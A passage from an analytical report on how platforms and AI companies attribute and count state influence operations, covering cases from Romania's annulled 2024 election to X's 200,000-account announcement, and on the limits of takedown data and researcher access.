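American intelligence agencies use a published scale in which "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, and they state separately how much confidence they have in the evidence. Meta also writes "likely" in its threat reports but doesn't give a number, so readers can't tell whether it means 55% or 95%.

Doubt also accumulates from one claim to the next. Suppose an attribution to a state depends on all four claims, and an investigator is 70% sure of each one, assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance that all four are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, so the attribution is probably false even though each step was likely.

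"Linked to" is even vaguer, since it can mean that two networks shared an IP address, that they hired the same web designer, or that a ministry employed the operators. Meta reported in 2025 that a small network aimed at Moldova had "direct links to individuals based in Russia", and took this as confirmation that the campaign was directed from abroad. Meta disclosed that the network had five accounts and spent about $24 on advertisements, but did not say what the links were.

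Outside researchers used to check some of the platforms' attributions. DiResta writes that in October 2022 Twitter gave them posts from six networks, three of which it had linked to China and three to Iran. Over the years, her group at Stanford sometimes found further evidence for a platform's conclusions about a network and sometimes didn't. The researchers could test whether the accounts' behaviour fitted the attribution, but they couldn't repeat the platforms' analysis because the platforms didn't share IP addresses or login records. Platforms have good reasons to withhold this data, including their users' privacy and the risk of showing operators what gave them away.

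### Attributions that changed

In October 2018 Twitter released the posts of 3,841 accounts that it had tied to the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that ran fake American personas. In 2019 it reattributed 228 of them (about 6%) to Venezuela, saying that further investigation had made it more confident of a link to that country. Researchers who had already downloaded the data had been studying some Venezuelan accounts as Russian ones. They had little chance of noticing the mistake, because Twitter used its own evidence to correct it.

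The Hamilton 68 dashboard began with much weaker evidence. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project based in Washington, launched it in August 2017 to show which topics were popular among about 600 Twitter accounts it linked to Russian influence. The Alliance kept the list secret. News organisations cited the dashboard as evidence of what Russian bots or trolls were promoting.

Twitter employees reconstructed the list from the dashboard's requests for data. According to internal emails that the journalist Matt Taibbi published in 2023, they counted 644 accounts, 36 of them registered in Russia, and concluded that many of the 644 belonged to ordinary people, often American conservatives. The place of registration isn't conclusive on its own, because a competent Russian operator would have hidden it. But Twitter could also see how people used the accounts, and its staff still found little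 sign of Russian control.

The dashboard's makers replied that they had never said Russia controlled every account. Their published method did include users who repeated pro-Russian themes without any connection to Moscow. Their defence was accurate, but in making it they conceded the main problem. The label "linked to Russian influence" covered both a Russian operative and an American retiree who liked RT's articles, and nobody who cited the dashboard could say how many there were of each.

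Meta has made its attribution of one Iranian campaign more precise. The campaign, which the Toronto research group Citizen Lab named Endless Mayfly, used fake news sites and invented journalists. Meta first removed part of it in 2018, and in December 2025 it identified the operator as the International Union of Virtual Media (IUVM), an Iranian propaganda group.

Some of the evidence came from the campaign's websites. They had relied for years on one small Iranian hosting company and a few IP addresses, and in early 2024 many of the sites moved to new IP addresses at the same time. Newer sites aimed at the US election shared analytics tags, plugins and page footers. Meta searched the public web for this combination and found very few other examples. One led to an Iranian web designer who had operated a core part of the original network.

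A web designer can have several clients, so a shared designer alone might show only that the sites used the same supplier. The shared hosting and the coordinated move make a single operator much more likely. Outsiders can check some of this evidence, because website code is public and Meta published technical details. For the link to the state, Meta cites US sanctions, which describe IUVM as owned or controlled by Iran's Revolutionary Guards. That part of the attribution depends on evidence held by the US government, an adversary of Iran.

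### When researchers inherit the labels

Academic studies of state campaigns usually start from a platform's attributions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, used Twitter's archive to study whether governments coordinated their operations. They reported deliberate cooperation among thirteen states, including between Cuba and Venezuela and between Russia and Iran.

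Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, made the comparison with ordinary accounts that cast doubt on this finding. They took 26 campaigns and added accounts that had used the same hashtags during the same periods. For retweets and replies, they scored how suspicious each account's contact with another state's campaign was:

score = (contacts with the campaign / all the account's contacts) × (contacts with the campaign / the campaign's original posts)

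Suppose a campaign has published 100 original posts. An account that retweets ten posts, five of them from the campaign, scores 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.025. An account that retweets the same five posts among 1,000 others scores about a hundredth of that. With this formula, people therefore don't look suspicious merely because they retweet everything.

Pantè and colleagues ran 197 tests on these scores and on similarities such as shared links, and none was statistically significant. Compared with ordinary accounts, Qatar's accounts and those of a joint Egyptian and Emirati operation were no more connected than chance could explain (p = 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies), although they had seemed connected in the raw totals.

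The study undermines the claim that governments cooperate, but it does not prove that they never do. The operations' accounts looked more connected than the ordinary ones in only nine of the 197 tests. If the two groups were alike, one would expect this in roughly half the tests. The ordinary accounts may have been unusually similar because the researchers had selected them by hashtag, which would make real cooperation harder to detect. The tests also compare whole groups, so ten cooperating accounts among several thousand would barely affect the result.

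Both studies also accept Twitter's decision about which state each account belonged to. Wrong labels could create the pattern the studies were looking for. If Twitter had left the 228 Venezuelan accounts in its Russian set, their ordinary contact with other Venezuelan accounts would have looked like cooperation between Russia and Venezuela.

### The Russian bot farm of 2024

Investigators with legal powers can sometimes support all four claims. The U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024) that it had seized two internet domains and obtained warrants to search 968 X accounts. According to the department, Russian operators had used AI to create fictitious profiles for the accounts, many of them supposedly American, and had promoted Russian government positions through them.

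The accounts were connected by their email addresses, which the operators had registered on domains they controlled. This is stronger evidence than similar posts or a shared time zone, because strangers can't normally open addresses on somebody else's private domain. The department also said that a deputy editor-in-chief at RT had organised the development of the software, and that an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, led the group that used it. It said the Russian presidential administration had approved the group and helped to fund it.

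The Justice Department published the two affidavits in which the FBI set out its case. An agent can be prosecuted for lying in an affidavit, a risk that the unnamed officials who briefed The New York Times about AI agents in 2026 did not face. American, Canadian and Dutch agencies jointly published a technical description of the software, and X suspended the remaining accounts. Outsiders could therefore compare a detailed account of the system with what they had seen on X.

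The case is still not proved to the standard of a criminal trial. A judge can issue a warrant on probable cause after hearing only the government's side. The affidavits don't name the RT editor or the FSB officer, and no defendant has contested the evidence in court. The domain records can't show the internal Russian decisions, so readers have to trust the FBI's account of them. Even so, the published evidence is far more specific than a claim that the campaign is "linked to Russia".

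### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, had about 6% support in a poll taken days before the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. He won the round with about 23%, after his TikTok following had grown rapidly. On 2 December the Constitutional Court declined to annul the result. President Klaus Iohannis then declassified notes from the intelligence services and the interior ministry, and on 6 December the court annulled the whole election. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) calls the court's reversal deeply concerning.

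According to one of these notes, 25,000 TikTok accounts that supported Georgescu became highly active two weeks before the vote. *Why Romania's election was annulled and what happens next* reports that nearly 800 of them dated from 2016 and had mostly been dormant. The services also reported that organisers had coordinated supporters on Telegram and that one account had paid influencers $381,000. According to the Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia's Digital Trace in Romania's Political Crisis*, the services suspected a skilled marketing firm and thought a "state actor" might have orchestrated the activity. They strongly hinted at Russia but did not directly say it had tried to swing the election.

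The Brussels Signal opinion piece *Zero evidence* (2025) argues that the notes gave no real basis for the story of a Russian attack. It points out that the notes didn't mention foreign funding and that campaigns everywhere organise volunteers on Telegram. Those are good objections to the claim that Russia was responsible. They matter less to the case against the campaign's finances, because Georgescu had declared no spending, and undeclared payments could break Romanian law whoever made them.

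The court based its decision mainly on campaign finances and fairness. According to Dobrescu's summary, *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (2025), the court's reasons include undeclared funding, unlabelled campaign material, and the hidden use of digital technology and AI to give one candidate an advantage. The summary doesn't name a foreign state. News reports often say that the court annulled the election because of Russian interference, which presents a suspicion in the intelligence notes as a finding by the judges.

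#### Who ran the accounts

TikTok revised its own description twice. On 6 December, TikTok (2024) first reported that the networks it had found specifically targeting the election were small and operated within Romania. One had 78 accounts and promoted Georgescu, and another had 12 and promoted a rival. On 17 December the company announced a network of 4,453 accounts run from Turkey, which mainly promoted the nationalist party AUR and, to a lesser extent, Georgescu. By 7 January it had added 22,764 accounts to that network and concluded that somebody had paid a seller of fake engagement to post the comments. It did not know the customer's identity or location.

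So the Turkish location was probably the supplier's. *Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu's TikTok Campaign Playbook* (Šlerka, 2025) describes similarly misleading clues in leaked documents from the criminal investigation. The computers that controlled one network of more than 20,000 accounts had Turkish IP addresses, but the accounts used email addresses from Rambler, a Russian service. An investigator might blame Turkey based on the IP addresses alone, or Russia based on the email addresses alone, but neither clue identifies the customer.

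Almost anyone could have been the customer. Šlerka's colleagues tested a website that prosecutors had connected to the campaign by buying 1,000 likes for a cat video. The likes cost less than three euros and arrived within minutes.

The 25,000 accounts in the intelligence notes remain disputed. The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026) used subpoenaed TikTok documents. As bne IntelliNews explains in *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*, TikTok told Romanian and EU officials that it had neither found nor seen evidence of a coordinated network of that size. But TikTok reported removing a network of 27,217 accounts that partly supported Georgescu.

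Both statements can be true if they refer to different networks. Romanian prosecutors describe two, the one with Turkish addresses and another of 25,000 accounts that became active shortly before the vote. TikTok's network resembles the first in size, apparent location and reliance on comments. Nobody outside the investigation can check whether the second existed, because neither the prosecutors nor TikTok has published a list of accounts. The committee and TikTok both have a stake in the dispute. The committee's report accuses Europe of a decade of censorship, and TikTok had reason to play down a failure on its platform.

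#### Who paid

The evidence about money is better, and it points to several payers. Prosecutors charged Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian businessman, with 265 counts of bribing voters. They say he sent $879,521 in TikTok gifts, which recipients can convert into cash, and smaller sums by other routes, for a total of a little under $1 million. Experts cited in Romania Insider's *Romanian authorities reveal massive financing for pro-Russian presidential candidate Calin Georgescu* estimated that the campaign cost more than €50 million. The payments in the charges amount to about 2% of that, so either most of the money is still unaccounted for or the estimate was far too high.

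Part of the campaign began with the National Liberal Party, which was running against Georgescu. The party had hired an agency, Kensington Communication, which used the marketing platform FameUp to recruit about 130 influencers. Euronews (2024) reports that the influencers described the qualities of a future president without naming one, and that some wrote "Calin Georgescu" in the comments. Their videos received 2.4 million views. The Snoop journalists who broke the story relied on a confidential source at the tax authority.

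Kensington denied promoting Georgescu and filed a criminal complaint. In SpotMedia's *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu*, the agency says somebody changed its hashtag on FameUp without its involvement, replacing a word for seriousness with "verticality". FameUp denies working for Georgescu. If both companies are telling the truth, a third party diverted the campaign. Otherwise, one of them, or somebody in the Liberal Party, knew more than they have admitted. Neag and Cristea (2026) report in *Doi ani de la alegerile anulate* that prosecutors were still working on the case two years later.

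A third trail leads abroad. Šlerka describes offers of €1,000 per video from FA Agency, a supposedly South African company. Journalists at Le Monde traced the agency to the Polish branch of a gambling marketing group, with alleged ties to a Ukrainian advertising agency. The client is still unknown, and an investigator who stopped at South Africa, Poland or Ukraine could have published a plausible but wrong attribution.

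#### Whether Russia directed it

In September 2025, Romania's prosecutor general, Alex Florența, went further than the intelligence notes and concluded that Russia had orchestrated a large hybrid campaign around the election, including bots and trolls (Romania Insider, *Romania's cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says*, 2025). He called Georgescu the "beneficiary" of Russia's actions (Marica, *Former presidential candidate Călin Georgescu sent to trial for complicity*), but a person can benefit from a campaign without arranging it or even knowing about it. The prosecutors also sent Georgescu to trial for complicity in an attempted coup, and a conviction would not by itself show who paid for the TikTok accounts.

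French officials also reported signs of a foreign state's involvement, according to SpotMedia's *France*. Their statement counts as separate support only if they had their own evidence rather than relying on the Romanian notes.

Nicușor Dan won the repeated election in May 2025. On 27 November 2026 he said that the court had annulled the original vote because of undeclared campaign spending, not Russian influence, Popescu (2026) reports in *Nicușor Dan*. On 3 December he said that Georgescu had had connections with Russia and had profited from a Russian disinformation campaign, according to Veridica's *Nicuşor Dan spune că are informaţii despre conexiunile lui Călin Georgescu*. The two statements are compatible, because the first is about the court's legal grounds and the second is about Russia's conduct. Dan gave no details of the connections but promised them in a forthcoming report.

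AUR has already published its own report, which runs to more than 400 pages and accuses the court, the secret services and the European Commission, according to Rachieru's *Ce cuprinde raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024* (2026). Neither AUR nor Dan is neutral, since the party was the main beneficiary of the largest network that TikTok removed and Dan became president through the repeated election. The European Commission's inquiry into TikTok was still open in January 2026, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026).

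The public evidence supports the claims that somebody bought fake engagement and that Peșchir paid influencers, although his case concerns where the money went, not where he got it. The evidence doesn't yet establish that Russia directed either activity. Two business records could resolve much of the dispute. The fake-engagement seller's invoices might identify its customer, and FameUp's logs should show who changed the hashtag.

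## Takedown reports: what platforms and AI companies count and leave out

TikTok's count of fake accounts in Romania's election rose from 90 to more than 27,000 in about a month. A court had already annulled the election, so most of the increase probably came from TikTok finding existing accounts rather than operators opening new ones.

A takedown report is a company's public description of accounts or networks it has removed. Much of what outsiders know about influence operations comes from these reports, and researchers also use the accounts in them to test detectors.

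### From a lead to a published case

An investigation starts with a lead, such as an alert from the company's own software, a journalist's question or a tip from another company. Meta discloses little about its leads. In its August 2026 report, it explains how it found the network in only four of the nine short case studies. It attributes three of those discoveries to its own investigations and the fourth to OpenAI's tip about the Burke Institute.

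Investigators then work outwards from the first suspicious accounts to others that share devices, IP addresses or habits. If they conclude that the group breaks the rules, the platform removes its accounts. An AI company such as OpenAI can ban ChatGPT accounts and search social platforms for text generated with them, but it can't take the posts down.

Finally, the company chooses what to publish. Meta says it removed several clusters tied to the Social Design Agency, a Russian public relations company, but describes only one in detail, as an example.

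A published case usually gives the number of accounts and pages, their followers, any advertising, the countries involved and a sentence on attribution. For one Russian network aimed at Hungary's 2026 election, Meta lists 6 Facebook accounts, 4 pages, about 15,200 followers and about $1,400 in advertising. Meta also posts technical indicators on the code-sharing site GitHub so other investigators can search for the same operators.

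OpenAI gives fewer numbers for the data-centre campaign. It describes "a cluster" of ChatGPT accounts and "a set" of X accounts without giving the size of either, and doesn't say how many posts it found.

### What the reports leave out

Nobody can work out an error rate from Meta's takedown figures. Meta doesn't estimate how many of the accounts it removed were genuine, or how many operations it missed. It also doesn't disclose how many suspicious groups its investigators examined and cleared, or share the logins and IP addresses that outsiders would need to check its conclusions.

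The number of cleared groups affects how many published cases are likely to be wrong. Suppose investigators recognise 90% of real operations and wrongly condemn 5% of genuine groups. If they examine 20 operations and 20 genuine groups, they will remove 18 operations and one genuine group, so about 5% of their removals will be mistakes. If their software instead sends them 20 operations and 180 genuine groups, they will remove 18 operations and nine genuine groups, so a third of their removals will be mistakes. The published case studies could look similar in both scenarios, so readers could not tell from them which error rate applied.

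A rare count of dropped leads comes from the Election Integrity Partnership, a project on the 2020 US election that DiResta helped run. The State Department's Global Engagement Center sent the project 15 tips relevant to its work, and the researchers thought nine were worth passing to a platform. The platforms made their own decisions and ignored some of what the project sent. Outsiders know this only because Representative Jim Jordan released the documents during a dispute over whether the project had engaged in censorship.

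### What Meta's totals by country measure

Meta keeps a running total, by country of origin, of the networks it has removed since 2017. Social Media Today reported the late 2024 figures, which can be compared with those in the August 2026 report.

| Origin | Late 2024 | August 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 39 | 53 | 14 |
| Iran | 31 | 41 | 10 |
| China | 11 | 14 | 3 |

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) refers to these countries as "the three leading sources" of foreign activity. More exactly, they are the leading sources of the networks Meta found, and that number depends on two things:

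networks found = networks active × share of them that investigators find

Meta's totals of 53 Russian networks and 14 Chinese ones could arise even if each country had run exactly 100. The share of networks Meta finds is unknown for both countries and could easily differ between them, since investigators may have better language skills for one country, receive more tips about it or search harder before certain elections.

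A gap in the record can also mean either that a campaign paused or that it went undetected. Meta saw no activity on its platforms from Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that relies on copies of real websites, for more than a month after late January 2026. Meta treats this as a pause by the operators. Evading detection would have left the same gap, but the operators returned with the same crude tactics, which makes a pause more likely.

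The totals also depend on what Meta counts as one network. These are the Facebook and Instagram accounts in the nine case studies, leaving out pages and groups:

| Origin | Networks | Accounts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 1 | 1,259 |
| Iran | 3 | 180 |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria | 1 | 88 |
| Russia | 3 | 37 |
| France and Spain | 1 | 14 |

Russia and Iran have the most networks, but a single Israeli company's network had 80% of the accounts. Meta thinks the freelancers in the France and Spain network were probably working for Russians, but it counts networks by geographic origin, so this one may not be among Russia's 53. Doppelganger's operators have spread their work over several smaller campaigns. If Meta counts each of those as a network, Russia's total will rise even if the same people are doing the same amount of work.

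Trends over time are also hard to read because the reporting schedule has changed. Meta (2024) lists monthly reports on coordinated inauthentic behaviour from early 2020 to early 2022, then quarterly ones. In the updated list, Meta (2026) labels its reports from December 2025 onwards as semiannual. A chart of cases by publication date would show gaps and spikes caused by the schedule. The labels can also mislead, because the report for the "second half" of 2026 came out in August and mostly covers the first half.

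The unofficial *META CIB & Threat Dashboard* combines 71 of Meta's reports and lists 214 operations between April 2018 and the end of 2025, 156 of them with confirmed advertising spending. This makes the operations easier to compare, but the dashboard can't include any that Meta didn't publish.

### Wrongful removals

Meta has estimated that about one in ten of its content removals is a mistake. A company can make such an estimate by having reviewers recheck a random sample of removals against the written rules.

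Even these measurements depend on the reviewers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that nudity and violent content had become more prevalent. It attributes the rise largely to changes in how the company trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected how they labelled the samples.

The one-in-ten figure doesn't apply to influence operations. Meta removes millions of posts, many of them automatically, but specialists investigate a network before removing it. This should make mistakes rarer. The mistakes are also harder to find, because a reviewer can reread a post but can't tell from a page who runs it. An appeal doesn't reveal who runs it either, since a foreign operator and a wrongly accused citizen would both claim to be genuine. The error rate for network removals could be well below 10% or above it.

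It is also unclear what should count as an error. In July 2018 Facebook removed a page called "Resisters", which it had identified as fake, and cancelled the page's listing for a protest in Washington. Five genuine pages were co-hosting the event, and more than 600 people had said they would attend. Activists objected that the protest was real and that they were organising it. Facebook may have been right about the page, and if it was, a count of wrongly removed networks would not include this case.

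### The data-centre campaign

OpenAI published its report on the data-centre campaign in June 2026. Ben Nimmo, its principal investigator, told CyberScoop that "this was not a case of an influence operation creating a debate" and that he saw no sign the campaign had succeeded.

On 27 August, X reported 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, which it called a bot farm. Its statement, quoted in Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (2026), described 200 of them (0.1%) as "posting in a manner that could manipulate a legitimate debate" about AI and energy. X published a few screenshots but no account names, engagement figures or evidence for the link to China. It also didn't say what the other 199,800 accounts had been doing.

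TechSpot (2026) reported that at least two of the images in X's announcement had already appeared in OpenAI's report. Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, tried to reconstruct what X had left out. He gave his findings to Business Insider, and TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* summarises them.

Linvill spotted an obscure hashtag in X's screenshots, "capacityauction", which OpenAI had listed among the campaign's hashtags. It refers to an auction in which a power grid operator buys generating capacity for future years. He searched for the hashtag in a Clemson archive of data from suspended X accounts and found 90 posts, all from January. He identified at least 59 of the accounts, none of which had received any engagement. They had typically posted two or three times before X suspended them.

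X had apparently dealt with these accounts about seven months before announcing them. Its statement didn't make that clear, and Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reported that it was uncertain what action X would take.

Linvill's evidence supports a slightly weaker claim than his conclusion that "No real humans saw these posts about data centers." People can see a post without liking it or replying, and his sample covered only 59 of the 200 accounts. The sample wasn't random, because he found the accounts through a hashtag that few people would look up. OpenAI had also seen the campaign use the more common "datacenters", which might have attracted more readers. Still, his findings fit OpenAI's, and nobody has published evidence that the other accounts did better.

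#### How the larger number travelled

Politicians mostly used the larger number. Representative Anna Paulina Luna cited the 200,000 accounts and wrote that America's divisions were "largely manufactured by foreign countries like China", according to Benzinga's *Anna Paulina Luna Says China Is 'Manufacturing' US Political Divisions* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz discussed the case on his podcast a few days later. Benzinga's *Ted Cruz Warns Beijing Is Using Bot Farms* (2026) paraphrases his remarks as referring to "over 200,000 Chinese bot farms", although the figure counted accounts.

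Others inferred that the campaign had worked. Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* (2026) quotes Representative Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat, saying of foreign operations in general that "it has been working", and the investor Shaun Maguire claiming that negative feeling about data centres "started with China". The article acknowledges that X hadn't disclosed how many views the posts received.

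The timing fits badly with Maguire's explanation. The posts Linvill found had stopped in January, but in University of Pennsylvania surveys, opposition to new local data centres rose by 12 percentage points between February–March and early August, to 61%. Other Chinese accounts may have kept posting, but X's announcement is not evidence that they changed anyone's mind.

The claim also appears in the OECD's AI incident monitor, which uses AI to write its entries and warns that they don't represent the OECD's official views. The entry, *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026), classifies the harm as "realized, not just potential" because the bots were actively posting. It also describes the posts as misinformation, although X had not called any of their claims false. A researcher who counted incidents in this database would count the campaign as successful.

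The accounts also promoted bystanders. One of X's screenshots showed an article they had linked to from the Southern Maryland Chronicle, a local news site. Its publisher told the Free Beacon that the site had no relationship with the accounts and hadn't asked for the promotion.

#### Who benefits from the story

Like OpenAI, X has a stake in data centres, because its owner, Elon Musk, has AI businesses that need them. Samuel Woolley, a propaganda researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, told Business Insider that every report he had seen on Chinese data-centre propaganda came from a technology company with a "vested interest". Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reports that AI industry groups concede they can't say how many of the critical posts come from China.

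OpenAI would benefit if people believed China was behind the opposition, yet it reported that the campaign had failed and that the public's concerns were sincere. Those findings are more credible because they go against its interest. X's announcement is harder to assess because it leaves out the facts that could have made the campaign look unimportant.

The missing context could also show that the farm wasn't mainly political. Ichikawa and colleagues studied coordinated Chinese-language accounts and found that almost none of their posts were political. The 200 accounts may have been a dedicated group, or the farm may have rented them out for a few days.

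Twitter gave more detail when it announced an operation of similar size in August 2019. Zhang (2026) reports in *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* that Twitter separated 936 core accounts that had targeted Hong Kong's protests from a spam network of about 200,000. Twitter also said it had suspended the larger group before those accounts became substantially active.

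### Whether companies catch only the clumsy operations

If companies catch only careless operators, the failure of the campaigns they publish is weak evidence about the ones they miss. The data-centre team was careless. It hid behind VPNs to use an American company's chatbot, then gave that company its internal work reports. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for such operations emphasises Chinese models that operators run themselves. If the team had used only those models, OpenAI would have had nothing to read.

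Meta's cases are less one-sided. Meta caught one Iranian network that used only American and Canadian IP addresses to pose as US residents, and another that kept separate devices and staff for each of its brands. But Meta itself calls many of these operators "sophisticated", and catching skilled opponents makes a company look better. It would be more informative to know how long each network ran before its removal, but the case studies rarely include that.

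Meta argues that detection based on behaviour still works against operations that use AI, because behavioural and technical signals led it to the networks in its report. This reasoning is as circular as testing detectors on takedown data, because Meta could say the same whether it had caught nine networks out of ten or nine out of a thousand.

Unlike spying, an influence operation can't be entirely secret, because people have to see its posts even if they don't know who runs it. An operation that reaches millions gives journalists, researchers and rivals many chances to notice something odd, so a huge operation is less likely than a small one to go unsuspected. Operations that pay real influencers, as in Romania, are harder to notice this way because the accounts are genuine and only the payment is secret.

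X has suggested that far more accounts exist than it has announced. Zhang reports that in January 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, wrote that the Chinese government had "a pool of 5–10 million accounts" for flooding search results. If he was right, the farm X announced in August would equal 2% to 4% of that pool in size. Bier published no evidence for the number, and accounts that bury news under pornography may be unrelated to debates about American energy.

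Leaks and court cases provide a partial check on takedown reports because they expose operations independently of the platforms' own detection. When the US Justice Department identified 968 accounts in the Russian bot farm of 2024, X suspended those that remained. If X had disclosed how many it had already caught, outsiders could have calculated its recall, the share of the identified accounts it had detected, for one fairly careful operation.

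### Planting fake activity

Investigators can also create the activity themselves and see how much the platform removes. Researchers at the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, have repeatedly paid commercial sellers for fake likes, comments, views and followers, recorded which accounts delivered them, and later checked what was still there.

In 2019 the centre spent €300 on 3,530 comments, 25,750 likes, 20,000 views and 5,100 followers across Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. Four weeks later, about four-fifths of the purchases were still online. The centre also reported a sample of the accounts to the platforms, and more than 95% of them were still active three weeks later.

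This measures recall directly, at about 20% after four weeks, and doesn't depend on any platform's cooperation. But it applies only to cheap engagement from commercial sellers. State operations with carefully built personas might be harder to find. Recall for political operations could also be higher, because platforms may put their best investigators on political networks and neglect a few thousand likes on a harmless post. The 2019 result is also too old to describe any platform now.

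A more realistic test would plant a whole campaign, which raises an ethical problem because it would deceive real users about politics. Antonakaki and Ioannidis avoided this by adding their invented Telegram channels to a copy of the data, but that tests a researcher's detector, not the platform's. A platform could let outsiders run a harmless campaign, such as one promoting an invented brand of biscuits, on the live service without warning its investigators. The testers could then vary how carefully they hid the campaign and measure recall at each level.

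### Estimating what two teams both missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture–recapture, could estimate the number of influence operations. Suppose one team finds 40 networks, another finds 25, and 10 networks are on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 40, or a quarter. If it finds a quarter of all networks, its 25 imply a total of 100:

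estimated total = (40 × 25) / 10 = 100

Together, the teams know of 55 different networks, so they would have missed 45. With numbers this small, the estimate is rough even if the method's assumptions are correct. Allowing only for chance, the 95% range for the total number of networks is about 60 to 130.

The assumptions are unlikely to be correct for influence operations:

| Assumption | How it can fail | Effect on the estimate |
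|---|---|---|
| The teams search independently | One team tips off the other | Too low |
| All networks are equally easy to find | Both teams catch the careless ones | Too low |
| Both teams search the same population | One concentrates on Russia, the other on China | Too high |
| The teams can tell when they have found the same network | They describe one campaign in different ways | Too high |
| The population stays the same | Operations start and stop between the searches | Usually too high |

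Tips between teams can change the estimate a lot. If the second team knew about five of the ten shared networks only because the first team had told it, it found 20 on its own, five of which the first team also had. The estimate becomes 40 × 20 / 5, or 160. OpenAI's tip to Meta about the Burke Institute created this kind of overlap, so anyone comparing the two companies' lists would have to exclude it.

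Operations that neither team could ever find are a worse problem, because capture–recapture can estimate only how many findable networks the teams happened to miss. If another 100 undetectable operations exist, both lists stay the same, and so does the estimate of 100.

Matching is also difficult in practice. OpenAI described a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, and X described 200 accounts inside a farm of 200,000 without naming any of them. Linvill had to use posts and images to connect the two reports. If researchers missed two of the ten matches in the example, the estimate would rise from 100 to 125.

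Companies could improve such estimates by publishing when they found each network and whether the lead was their own. At present, outsiders can only do spot checks. The Stanford Internet Observatory once looked on X for accounts that Meta had identified and found dozens still active, including 81 linked to China. DiResta doesn't say how many accounts the Observatory looked for, so we can't tell what share X had left up.

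### Who can check a takedown

Twitter used to publish much more. From 2018 it released archives of posts from state-linked accounts it had removed, and by 2022 it was sharing such data with a group of approved researchers, the Twitter Moderation Research Consortium. The Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. In the last release before Musk bought the company, the observatory and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab could check both what six networks had posted and whether anyone had responded, and they found that responses were rare.

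Twitter's releases left out the technical evidence and any operations the company had missed, but similar data would have answered most of the questions about X's 200 accounts within days.

The arrangement broke down after congressional investigators and other critics portrayed contacts between platforms, researchers and government agencies as censorship. The Stanford observatory had largely shut down by mid-2024. DiResta attributes its closure to political pressure. Stanford denied that outside pressure had made it dismantle the observatory and pointed out that the founding grants were running out.

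In the European Union, researchers now have a legal right to some of this data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The article covers services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated as very large. Researchers can ask these platforms directly for data that is already public, such as posts and their engagement counts. Since 29 October 2025, they can also apply for non-public data through the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, which is often Ireland.

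For non-public data, the regulator checks that applicants belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. The project must also concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include threats to elections and public debate. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information.

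A vetted researcher could in principle request data that takedown reports omit, such as a sample of the networks that investigators examined and cleared, which would allow an outside estimate of the error rate. But platforms can argue that the security exception protects the signals they use to catch operators. The data may also no longer exist if a platform deletes the records of suspended accounts. Researchers could request an AI company's prompt logs only if the Commission has designated the service concerned.

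In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data too burdensome, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Even if platforms complied fully, the law would be of limited use in the data-centre case, because a researcher who wanted to know what X's other 199,800 accounts were doing would first have to show that those accounts posed a risk in Europe.

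## Reach: whether real people saw the campaign

X never disclosed how many people had seen the data-centre posts. Outside investigators can rarely observe reach, the number of real people outside an operation who saw its content, so they count other things, all of which an operator can inflate:

| What investigators count | How an operator can inflate it |
|---|---|
| Output (posts, articles, videos) | Publish more, by hand or with a model |
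| Followers | Buy them, or trade follows with strangers |
| Views | Buy them, or have the operation's own accounts open the post |
| Engagement (likes, replies, reposts) | Have some of the operation's accounts respond to others |

If 50 fake accounts each post ten times a day and like all of each other's posts, every post gets 49 likes and the network collects 24,500 likes a day, even if no real person reads the posts. DiResta warns that networks often work this way, with some accounts writing posts and others amplifying them.

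A platform can count real viewers much more accurately, because it can log which accounts opened a post and exclude the operation's own. Meta's case studies usually give follower counts instead, but followers are cheap to buy, as the NATO centre in Riga showed in its 2019 test.

### Six networks and 705,864 tweets

Influence networks can post a lot and get little response. In *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms*, DiResta, Cryst and colleagues counted 705,864 tweets from the six networks that Twitter released to researchers in October 2022. Of these tweets, 592,333 (84%) had no likes.

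That percentage probably makes the operators look less effective than they were. The data include retweets, and Twitter credits a like on a retweet to the original post. One account retweeted other people more than 300 times a day for about two months, adding about 20,000 tweets that had little chance of getting a like.

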